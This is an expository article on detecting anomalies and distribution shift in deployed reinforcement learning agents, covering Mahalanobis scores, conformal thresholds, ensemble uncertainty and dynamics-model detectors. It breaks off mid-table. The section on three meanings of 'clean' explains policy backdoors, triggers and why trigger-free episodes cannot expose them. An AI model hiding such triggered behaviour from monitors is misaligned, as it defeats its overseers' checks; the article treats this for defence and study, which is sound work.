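# Detecting anomalies and distribution shift in deployed reinforcement learning agents

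## How an anomaly detector for a trained agent works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used this method to control robots, fusion plasmas and simulated spacecraft. They usually freeze the agent when training ends, so it stops learning and applies the same rule to every input from then on.

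That rule returns an action for every possible input. If a camera gets dirty, a motor jams or the wind blows harder than it did in training, the agent keeps acting, and its output may not show that the situation is unfamiliar. An anomaly detector is a second program that runs alongside the frozen agent, compares incoming data with a record of normal operation and raises an alarm when the two no longer match. Much of the literature calls this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where "distribution" means the range of data that the training conditions produce and how often each kind occurs.

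### The decision process and the closed loop

Researchers describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

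In LunarLander, a convenient example, an agent must land a simulated craft gently on a pad. The state is eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, how fast the tilt is changing, and two flags, one per leg, that switch to 1 when that leg touches the ground. At each step the agent picks one of four actions: fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing. The policy is the function, here a small neural network, that maps those eight numbers to an action. For *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for anomaly detectors, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained such a policy for 210,000 steps, then froze it and used the same copy in every later test.

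A transition is one step of interaction (state, action, next state), and a trajectory is the sequence of transitions from the start of an episode to its end. A detector usually has only the trajectory to work with. The reward is often unavailable after deployment because computing it may require a human judge or extra monitoring equipment (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*).

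Methods for detecting anomalous images do not carry over directly to agents, because an agent's actions help determine its next input. An image classifier's wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Müller and colleagues give the example of a shelf that somebody has moved. The agent runs into it and knocks down the goods, which leaves an obstacle in the path and a damaged agent. One small change has led to several anomalies, most of them caused by the agent. A fault too slight to notice at first may therefore become obvious later, but by then the harm may be done, and the data after the fault mix the fault itself with the agent's reactions to it.

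The loop also limits how experimenters can test a detector. They can imitate a noisy sensor by adding noise to a recording, but they can't imitate a jammed engine this way, because the recorded craft would keep flying as if the engine still worked. Mittag and colleagues therefore apply engine and physics faults in their benchmark while the simulation runs, and edit recordings only for faults in the observations. Even the edited recordings are a simplification, because a real lander would act on a false altitude reading and the recorded one never did. Müller and colleagues made a broader criticism of this kind in 2022. The published tests they reviewed mostly added noise to observations or swapped in frames that looked very different, which reduces the problem to ordinary pattern recognition where the agent is only a source of images.

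### Sensory, semantic and harmful anomalies

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, divide anomalies by the part of the decision process that changes. A sensory anomaly, such as noise on a velocity reading or a smudge on a lens, changes what the agent observes but not the environment's dynamics. A semantic anomaly changes the transition function P itself, for example through a change in gravity or a new wind. The terms come from image classification, where "semantic" refers to the labels, so the name fits a little loosely in reinforcement learning, where the data have no labels.

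This division affects which detector to use, because a smudged lens produces readings that may look wrong on their own, while altered gravity can leave every reading plausible and show up only in how one state follows from another.

Some cases do not fit this scheme neatly. When an engine jams, the sensors work and the physics is unchanged, but the craft does not do what the policy commanded. Logs normally record the command, so the physics appears to have changed. An agent can also reach a state that training hardly covered without any fault. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) call this state-based OOD execution and contrast it with environment-based OOD execution, in which the transition function differs from the one in training. Their example is a LunarLander craft moving at very high speed, which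 seldom happens under a trained policy.

These categories don't show whether an anomaly does any damage. The robot experiments in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) include a towel-folding policy trained only on white and grey towels. Given a towel of another colour, the robot usually failed but could succeed, even though the colour was equally unusual in both cases. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining failure only by task completion, regardless of how unusual the inputs are. Müller and colleagues reject the idea that every anomaly is dangerous, but they also describe an autonomous car whose only goal is to reach its destination and which ignores the signs of a forest fire beside the motorway. The fire may be irrelevant to the driving task as the designers defined it, but the operator would still want to know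 about it. An anomaly score measures how much the data differ from the reference, not the consequences, so somebody has to decide separately whether an alarm should stop the agent, hand control to a person or only be logged.

### Fitting a score to clean episodes

To build a detector, engineers run the frozen policy under conditions they believe to be normal and record the episodes as the clean reference. They use one part of the reference to fit a score, a function that returns a larger number the less a step looks like the reference. They then compute the score on another part, the calibration set, to choose a threshold. In deployment, the detector computes the score at every step and raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

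The parts of the clean data have to be separate because a fitted model describes the data it was fitted to better than it describes new data. A threshold set on the fitting data would be too low and cause too many false alarms. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, collected 30 clean episodes per policy for fitting, 20 for estimating how scores normally vary over an episode, 20 for setting the threshold and 20 for testing. Each group had its own random seeds. They also required the score at each step to use no information from after the next state, because a detector that needs the rest of the episode cannot give a warning during it.

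Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936, is about the simplest score that does useful work. Let x be the list of features at one step, μ the average of such lists in the clean reference, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair moves together. The squared distance is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

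This takes the gap between x and the average and measures it against the spread that clean data show in that direction. Suppose there are two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One might think of the lander's tilt and its sideways speed, suitably scaled. The formula then becomes

D²(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

The point (1, 1) has a squared distance of 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, while (1, −1) has a squared distance of 3.8/0.19, or 20. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the centre, and each feature is only one standard deviation from its average, so checking each feature separately would pass both. The point (1, −1) scores higher because its features deviate in opposite directions, when they normally move together. If the clean data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 59% of clean points score above 1.05 and about one in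 22,000 scores above 20.

The method assumes that the clean data form a single elliptical cloud, but LunarLander's leg flags violate this assumption because they are always 0 or 1. The inverse of Σ also becomes unstable when features are nearly redundant or data are scarce, so practitioners add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it.

The choice of x matters more. If x holds only the current state, the distance ignores the order in which states arrive. If a communication fault delivers every reading a few steps late, the distance stays small because each reading is still a state the lander passed through. Including the action and the next state in x as well lets Σ capture linear relationships among the three. Detectors with learned models of the dynamics can also capture nonlinear relationships.

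### Setting the threshold

The usual rule places the threshold at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores and accepts that about 5% of normal steps will set off the alarm. Conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out as a general recipe, turns this rule of thumb into a guarantee. Take n calibration scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate α. Sort the scores and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, with

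k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new normal observation then exceeds the threshold with probability at most α.

The proof assumes that the n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. It exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score only if it has one of the top n + 1 − k ranks, which happens with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), and this is at most α. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) calls this the quantile lemma. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution because every rank is equally likely.

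With 100 calibration scores and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th smallest score. Using the 95th would allow a false-alarm probability of 6/101, or 5.9%. The correction matters more when there are fewer scores. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on 19 successful runs at α = 0.05, so k is 19 and the threshold is the highest score across the runs. With 18 runs, k would still be 19, but there would be no 19th score, so no finite threshold could guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the correction and therefore treats its stated false-alarm level as approximate.

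The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 19 runs, there is a 0.9¹⁹ chance, about 13.5%, that all of them score below the 90th percentile of normal runs, in which case the real false-alarm rate is above 10%. The guarantee doesn't ensure that a score is useful for detecting anomalies, since a detector that output random numbers would satisfy it too.

Steps within an episode violate the exchangeability assumption. A lander's height at step 101 is almost its height at step 100, so high scores come in runs, and a shuffled episode would look nothing like a real one. Scores also drift as an episode proceeds, for instance because a learned model of the motion makes larger errors around ground contact. Twenty calibration episodes of 500 steps therefore yield 10,000 scores but far fewer independent pieces of evidence. In *Foundational World Models Accurately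 Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) reduce each trajectory to the maximum of its smoothed score and calibrate on those maxima, so only whole trajectories need to be exchangeable. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a threshold of the same kind and calls it simple but conservative. With this method, the twenty episodes above would provide only 20 calibration scores instead of 10,000. Whole trajectories also stop being exchangeable with the calibration set once hardware wears or sensors drift, so Ward and colleagues recommend refitting thresholds in long deployments.

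The meaning of "5% false alarms" also depends on whether the detector is calibrated on steps or on episodes. At 5% per step, a normal episode of 1,000 steps produces 50 false alarms on average. Correlation between steps clusters these alarms but doesn't change the average. In the 2026 comparison by Mittag and colleagues, 14 of 15 detectors raised alarms on about 5% of clean steps, in episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps. At 5% per episode, an operator would see a false alarm in one episode out of twenty, so two papers can report the same percentage when their false alarm rates differ a thousandfold. Nasvytis and colleagues calibrate one of their detectors per episode, using the highest accumulated score in each held-out episode and aiming for alarms in 1% of clean episodes.

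Clean calibration data can limit only false alarms, but Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed rate of true detections. They set the threshold at the δ quantile of their model's errors on clean data, so a small δ gives a low threshold. If anomalous steps produce errors at least as large as normal steps do, at least 1 − δ of the anomalous errors will exceed the threshold, but so will about 1 − δ of the normal ones. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge the high false-positive rate and reduce it by using five models and raising an alarm only when all five errors exceed the threshold, which also reduces true detections. Clean data cannot confirm the guarantee's assumption that anomalous errors are at least as large as normal ones.

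### Measuring how well a detector works

Experimenters need to know which steps are anomalous to measure how well a detector works. They therefore introduce a fault at a chosen step, called the onset, and count every step from then on as anomalous. For a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of anomalous steps that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal steps that do.

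AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so a perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. On the late-readings fault described above, Mittag and colleagues measured 0.504 for Mahalanobis distance on LunarLander, which is essentially chance, as expected for states that are genuine but late. They compared each anomalous score with a clean one from the same timestep so that ordinary drift would not count as detection.

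AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. Precision depends on how common anomalies are, and so does the chance level of AUPRC, which is 0.5 when half the steps are anomalous and about 0.67 when a fault starts a third of the way through every episode. Anomalies are rare in real operation, so precision can be very low. If one step in 1,000 is anomalous and a detector catches 95% of those at a false-positive rate of 5%, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

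Another common figure is the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate. The experimenter lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the anomalous steps, then reports the fraction of normal steps it also flags. Zero is perfect, and an uninformative score gives about 0.95. Choosing this threshold requires scores from anomalous steps, so an operator who has only clean data cannot set a threshold this way.

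Detection delay is the number of steps from the onset of an anomaly to the first alarm. If no alarm comes, the delay is usually recorded as the remaining length of the episode. A detector with a good AUROC can still have a long delay. In the LunarLander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, the detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, took 271.9 steps on average out of a possible 334. It ranked the anomalous steps well, but few of them exceeded its threshold, which was set at the highest score in the held-out clean data. Delay also means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would "find" every fault after about 20 steps on average.

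### A limit on every detector

Some anomalies overlap so much with normal data that no score can separate them. Write P for the distribution of normal data, Q for the distribution of anomalous data, and A for the set of inputs on which a detector sounds its alarm. Its false-positive rate is P(A) and its true-positive rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap |Q(B) − P(B)| over all possible sets B. Since A is one such set,

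true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.3 and the operator tolerates 5% false alarms, no detector can catch more than 35% of anomalous inputs, even with a larger network or more training data. The same bound limits AUROC to at most ½ + d − d²/2 for a distance d, or 0.755 when d is 0.3.

Changing the detector's input can help. The distance between normal and anomalous data depends on what the detector receives, which may be a single state, a transition or a window of a hundred steps. Adding data to the input can only increase the distance or leave it unchanged. For example, late readings are nearly indistinguishable from normal ones as single states, but a late reading is often inconsistent with the action that should have changed it. Longer windows take more time to fill, however, which adds to the detection delay.

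### Three meanings of "clean"

Every step so far relies on clean reference data. Müller and colleagues explicitly assume that normal data are plentiful and easy to collect, and in a footnote they set aside the case where a few anomalies have slipped in. This assumption is often reasonable for accidental faults, since engineers can rerun the agent in the simulator where it was trained. It is much harder to defend when somebody may have tampered with the agent.

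A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a policy, usually by poisoning its training. The trigger is the observation or sequence of events that activates the backdoor, such as a small coloured patch in the corner of the screen. Without the trigger, the policy may behave just like one that has no backdoor.

With backdoors in the picture, "clean data" can refer to three different things:

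- An unpoisoned training set is the material from which the policy learned, free of the attacker's changes. Whoever holds one can train a new policy without the backdoor.
- Episodes from an unpoisoned policy show how an agent without a backdoor behaves. To record them one needs such an agent, and someone who already has it may have little use for the suspect one.
- Trigger-free episodes from a policy that may be poisoned are recordings of the suspect agent itself, made while no trigger was present.

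Someone who downloads a trained policy can often obtain only trigger-free episodes. If a backdoored policy behaves exactly like an unpoisoned one until the trigger appears, the two policies' trigger-free episodes have the same distribution (their total variation distance is zero), so no detector can tell from those episodes which policy produced them. The episodes can still serve as the reference for a monitor that watches the running agent and raises an alarm when a trigger, or the behaviour it causes, departs from the usual pattern. This works only if the episodes contain no triggers, because a detector that uses contaminated episodes as its reference may treat the attack as normal. Someone who does not know what the trigger looks like cannot check this directly.

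## Uncertainty in the agent's own value network

Some agents already contain a network that might also serve as an anomaly detector. In Q-learning, a widely used training method, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring how uncertain this network is about the value of the chosen action, and treating high uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. This would remove the need to fit a separate model of normal data, because the value network has already learned from that data.

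### Epistemic uncertainty and two ways to estimate it

Detecting unfamiliar states requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 follow-up by Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, uses cars on a motorway to explain how this differs from aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty is aleatoric if someone records how far each car travels in a fixed time but not its speed. The distances will vary, and recording more cars in the same way will never explain why. It is epistemic if the records include speed but every car has driven at the same speed. Nobody knows how far a faster car would get, but observing a few would settle it. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore be high in states that training hardly covered, and low in states that are noisy but familiar.

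A single network gives one estimate and no indication of how reliable it is, so both methods that Sedlmeier and colleagues tried produce several estimates and measure their spread.

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. Engineers normally use it only during training, to reduce overfitting, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards. The detector passes the same state through the network T times, with a different random set of neurons switched off each time. The 2019 experiments used T = 10 and kept each neuron on with probability 0.95. Concrete dropout, a variant, learns each layer's dropout rate instead.

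A bootstrapped ensemble trains several estimators on different random samples of the data. To save computation, Sedlmeier and colleagues let ten estimators share two hidden layers and gave each its own output, called a head. Each training example reached each head with probability 0.2, so each head learned from a different random sample of about a fifth of the data. A second version adds the output of a fixed random network. The heads learn to compensate for this output on familiar states but not on new ones, where their estimates should therefore stay further apart.

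In either case the uncertainty is the variance of the T estimates ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T:

Var = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σ ŷₜ)².

For example, an agent might be eight moves from a goal in a world where each move costs 1 except the last, which earns 100. Without discounting, the true value of its state is 100 − 7 = 93. Five heads that have seen this state often might return 92, 94, 93, 91 and 95, with a mean of 93 and a variance of 2. In a state none of them has seen, they might return 95, 40, 70, 15 and 80, with a mean of 60 and a variance of 830. Any alarm threshold between 2 and 830 would flag the second state. The variance doesn't depend on the true value, so if the heads returned the first five values for a state worth 0, the variance would still be 2.

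### The mirrored grid world

The 2019 experiment used a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, with a wall down the middle. In training, the agent started at a random position in the left half and had to reach a random goal in the right half, with the rewards given above. The test version swapped the two sides. Sedlmeier and colleagues saved copies of the agent during 10,000 training episodes and ran each copy in both versions, averaging 30 runs.

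If the method worked, uncertainty in the original grid would fall as training went on, and uncertainty in the mirrored grid would stay higher. Both bootstrapped ensembles behaved this way throughout, and the added random network widened the gap. With dropout, uncertainty in the original grid sometimes rose with more training, and although it was often higher in the mirrored grid early on, the order later reversed. If training had stopped while the order was reversed, the detector would have rated the original grid as more anomalous than the mirrored one.

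Sedlmeier and colleagues draw on earlier work for a plausible explanation of ordinary dropout's behavior: the random switching continues at the same rate however much data the network has seen, so the spread need not shrink. They expected concrete dropout to fix this, but it didn't.

The experiment compared averages over whole episodes and did not measure how many individual steps an alarm would catch. The 2020 follow-up measured this, using the mean uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation as its threshold. This threshold is fairly low, since about 16% of normal samples would exceed it if the uncertainties followed a bell curve. Sedlmeier and colleagues also replaced the single mirrored grid with a series of gradual shifts, and added a version of LunarLander in which the landing pad moved away from its training area. They reported the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision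 and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

Ensembles achieved F1 scores between 0.674 and 0.958 on the grid world and up to 0.903 on LunarLander, and generally did better as the shift grew. Concrete dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 on the grid world and between 0.280 and 0.484 on LunarLander. The ensembles' lowest grid-world score is barely above 0.667, the F1 from flagging every sample when half of them are anomalous. That score is low partly because of how the samples were labelled. The smallest shift moved the start and goal areas by one column each, so 64% of its combinations of start and goal columns could also have occurred in training, but the scoring counted all of them as anomalous.

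### Altered physics and corrupted images

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) applied the idea to standard tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they set gravity, masses, pole length and the force of each push to between a tenth and ten times their original values. They made similar changes to Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong with noise, blur and pixelation. They then kept the versions on which the trained agent failed, and compared dropout, ensembles and DropConnect, which switches off connections between neurons rather than the neurons themselves.

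Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that ensembles worked best overall. Their main reported figure is an AUROC of 0.993 for an ensemble on CartPole with a pole four times the normal length, but that was the best of five trials. The ensemble's mean was 0.883, compared with 0.880 for DropConnect. This was the only CartPole change for which they reported both methods, and the ensemble's main advantage was that its scores varied less between trials. On Pendulum, the ensemble's mean AUROC was only about 0.6 for a shortened pole and 0.573 for a lighter one, while dropout averaged 0.684 for a heavier one.

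In Pong, unlike in the grid world, a more badly degraded image did not reliably produce more disagreement in the ensemble. The ensemble's best score rose from 0.647 to 0.831 as random noise got worse, but fell from 0.910 to 0.841 with worsening blur and from 0.823 to 0.634 with coarser pixels.

### What later tests found

These early studies used small problems, and their ranking of the methods did not hold up everywhere. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) tested agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that trains both a policy network and a value network. They altered the physics of four simulated robots, and for four Atari games they used recordings of advanced levels that the agents had never reached. They compared dropout, ensembles and Masksembles, which gives a network a small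 fixed set of partly overlapping masks that each switch off different neurons. The table gives the AUROC with the spread of the value estimates as the anomaly score.

| Environment | Dropout | Ensemble | Masksembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Ant (robot) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Walker2d (robot) | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Swimmer (robot) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
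| Seaquest (game) | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (game) | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Berzerk (game) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Space Invaders (game) | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Dropout and ensembles both average about 0.61. The ensemble's 0.17 on Ant means that normal states usually received higher uncertainty than anomalous ones. Its 0.97 on Walker2d is weak evidence of good detection, because the policy there had collapsed and its normal episodes hardly varied.

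Adding the detector also reduced the agents' reward. On Ant, the ordinary agent earned 5,190, the Masksembles agent 4,885, the dropout agent 2,471 and the ensemble 989. Bykovets and colleagues suspect the cause is specific to methods like PPO, which need each network to learn from its own recent behaviour, whereas their ensemble members learned from shared data. They note that ensembles have done better with Q-learning. Still, the possible loss of reward matters for any agent, because these networks have to be part of its design before training starts. The method cannot be applied to an ordinary frozen agent, whose network has one head instead of ten and therefore no spread to measure.

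*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) still measures unfamiliarity by the variance across several value networks, though it acknowledges that variance alone does not separate noise from a real shift. In the robot experiments of *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, some unfamiliar requests received wrongly high values, so the planner chose skills that could not work. An ensemble caught such requests because its variance on them was about ten times as large as on familiar ones. The experimenters used examples of unfamiliar requests to measure that gap and set a separate threshold for each skill. An operator with only clean data could not calibrate thresholds this way. In the 2026 benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, a related score, based on disagreement between networks that predict the next state, had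 an average AUROC of 0.720.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Ensemble members usually share an architecture, a training method and most of their data, so they may generalize to new states in the same wrong way. If every way through the wall in the grid world is blocked, heads that have all learned to judge value mainly by distance to the goal will still return about 93, even though the agent can no longer reach the goal. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) suggest this kind of shared overconfidence as the likely reason for a result in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. On CartPole with severe disturbances, the variance of their ensemble's next-state predictions had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, while comparing the same predictions with the actual next states gave 0.96.

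A second weakness is that the value network receives the current state and an action, but not the next state. Even with perfect uncertainty estimates, changed dynamics can therefore raise its uncertainty only by leading the agent into unfamiliar states, which a good policy may prevent. In the CartPole tests by Haider and colleagues, severe disturbances reduced the agent's reward by only 2%, because it corrected for them and stayed among states familiar from training. In such a case, an alarm based only on states and actions has very little evidence of the change.

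### Asking an expert for help

An uncertainty alarm can be used to hand control to someone more competent, but this only helps if the alarm comes before the mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent that just runs to the right collects it every time. In the test levels the coin can be anywhere, and the agent tends to jump over it and keep running. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions.

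Trinh and colleagues trained a second agent on the test levels to serve as the expert. At each step, an uncertainty score determined whether the original agent or the expert acted. They first tried five scores based on the policy's probabilities for its possible actions, such as the highest probability or the entropy, which is large when the probabilities are nearly equal. These scores take little compute and work with an ordinary frozen policy, but they do not isolate epistemic uncertainty. For example, a policy can split its probability evenly between two equally good routes around an obstacle, even in a familiar state. When Bykovets and colleagues used scores of this type to detect unfamiliar Atari levels, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.53, or about chance.

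Over 1,000 test levels, the agent performed better with each of the five scores than it did without help. But it made most of its requests when it reached the far right wall, where the coin used to be. It rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of the level, so the signal usually came after the mistake.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map normal inputs into as small a sphere as possible and scores new inputs by their distance from the sphere's centre. It barely beat the action scores when applied to the raw images. It did better when applied to the policy's internal features, and its requests for help were spread over the whole level, but the requests had no visible connection with the coin. Requesting help at random with a fixed probability, a much cruder method, clearly beat the action scores and roughly matched Deep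 SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this worked because many of the random requests came early in the level, while the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to see whether better timing was possible. The controller that received the images asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and on none without it. The other, which received only the agent's internal features, asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The agent had always found the coin by running right, so it had no need to recognise it. A detector that uses only the agent's internal state cannot recover information the agent has discarded.

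*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) widened the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments with a benchmark called YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"). The benchmark covers grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, and subtracts reward for the expert's time. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Scores based on the action probabilities or the raw outputs behind them significantly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments. The benchmark measures total reward after this deduction, not whether each request came in time.

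Danesh and colleagues also trained controllers with access to the expert and the test conditions, as an upper bound. In 15 of the 19 environments, including the raw observations gave better results than using only the agent's internal features or action outputs. This fits the missing coin case, but the internal signals were useful in some environments. In a maze with a lethal lava gap, simple thresholds on them came close to the upper bound. In a box-packing task, a trained controller that received only the action probabilities scored 0.83, while the best method without access to the test conditions scored 0.73. Some of the lost performance there came from how the simple methods used the signal, since a fixed threshold can only trigger a request for help when one number is too low.

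## Prediction error under a learned dynamics model

A detector that also receives the next state has more direct evidence of changed dynamics. Engineers record clean episodes and train a network on them to predict the next state from the current one, usually together with the action. They run this dynamics model beside the frozen policy and compare each prediction with the actual next state. If gravity has doubled, a descending craft falls faster than the model predicts. This mismatch appears even when the policy compensates well enough to keep the craft in familiar states. Detectors based on the value network's uncertainty tend to miss that case.

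### An early benchmark of changed dynamics

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early benchmark from seven standard environments: CartPole, LunarLander, Acrobot (a two-part pendulum that must swing upwards) and four simulated walking or running robots. For each environment they recorded 10,000 clean episodes, plus 1,000 episodes for each of eight faults that started at a random time. The four sensor faults are random noise, a reading stuck at zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, and a slowly growing error. The other four change the dynamics through wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, or altered masses, lengths or engine power. They kept the faults mild enough that the agents did not fall or crash soon afterwards, because a crash is easy to detect and a warning by then is useless. For the four robots, for example, they raised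 gravity from 9.8 to at most 10.5 metres per second squared.

Their main detector is a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), with one network for each sensor reading. "Recurrent" means that it keeps a memory of earlier readings. An implicit quantile network takes a probability as an extra input and returns the value that the next reading should stay below with that probability. Given 0.9, for example, it is trained to return a value that nine readings in ten will not exceed. Training moves the output toward that value by penalizing a guess that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Feeding in random probabilities produces random samples of the next reading.

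Danesh and Fern took eight samples from each of five such models. Their anomaly score is the average absolute difference between the 40 samples and the actual observation. The models can predict further ahead by treating their own samples as new observations. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped detect slow sensor drift, which hardly shows from one step to the next, but one-step prediction was usually best for sudden sensor faults.

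Replacing the model's memory with a fixed window of recent readings lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot and from 0.87 to 0.80 on Ant, a four-legged robot. Using five models instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the environment. Danesh and Fern also tried three simpler predictors, and the AUROC averaged over all four predictors was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults but between 0.77 and 0.83 for changed dynamics.

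The detector was weaker at raising alarms. It added up scores over time and raised an alarm when the total passed a limit, a method called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). It took 5 to 7 steps on average to detect a fault, but it also raised false alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps. On CartPole, where the false-alarm rate was 18%, the average delay was 6.5 steps for sensor faults and 6.8 for changed dynamics. Random alarms on 18% of steps would have found the faults sooner, after five or six steps on average. Danesh and Fern concluded that practical use would require false-alarm rates orders of magnitude lower.

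### PEDM and the nearest sample

RIQN predicts from past observations and does not take the action as input, so if the policy suddenly fires an engine, the resulting jump in the observations may look like an anomaly. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) that Haider and colleagues designed for semantic anomalies does take the action as input.

To train it, they ran the frozen policy for 50 clean episodes, used 45 to fit the model and kept five for setting a threshold. PEDM is a bootstrapped ensemble of five networks. Given a state and an action, a network returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for every feature of the next state, which together describe a bell curve of likely values. For a feature whose actual next value is s′, the training loss is, up to a constant,

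½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²).

The second term penalises errors more heavily when the network predicts a small variance. The first term stops the network from avoiding this penalty by always predicting a large variance. If the network's typical error in some situation is e, the loss is lowest when σ² equals e², so the network learns to predict narrow distributions for predictable transitions and wide distributions for noisy ones. The predicted variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, while differences among the five networks reflect epistemic uncertainty.

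At each step in deployment, PEDM draws 200 samples from each network's curves, which makes 1,000 possible next states. It computes the squared difference between each sample and the actual next state, averaged over the features, and uses the smallest result as the anomaly score:

score = min over samples of (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − s′ᵢ)²,

where n is the number of features and ŝ is a sampled next state.

The smallest error is a sensible score because a normal outcome has to match only one of the possible outcomes. Suppose a ball hits the edge of an obstacle and may bounce left or right. If the samples cover both directions, about half of them will be far from where the ball goes, so the average error will be large even after a normal bounce, while the smallest error stays low. Haider and colleagues compared the minimum with the maximum, median and mean, and the minimum worked best in every scenario.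 Using the minimum does limit how many samples are useful. A bell curve gives every outcome some probability, so with enough samples, one would land close to any outcome, including an anomalous one. Haider and colleagues did not have this problem with 200 samples per network.

In an invented example, a craft is 10 metres up and falling at 2 metres per second with its engines off. Gravity is 10 metres per second squared and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. If the simulator updates the velocity before the height, after one step the velocity should be −3 metres per second and the height 9.70 metres. If gravity were half as strong, they would be −2.5 and 9.75. To keep the table short, each network provides one sample instead of 200.

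| Network | Sampled height | Sampled velocity | Error, normal gravity | Error, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.71 | −2.96 | 0.00085 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 9.69 | −3.03 | 0.00050 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 9.70 | −3.05 | 0.00125 | 0.153 |
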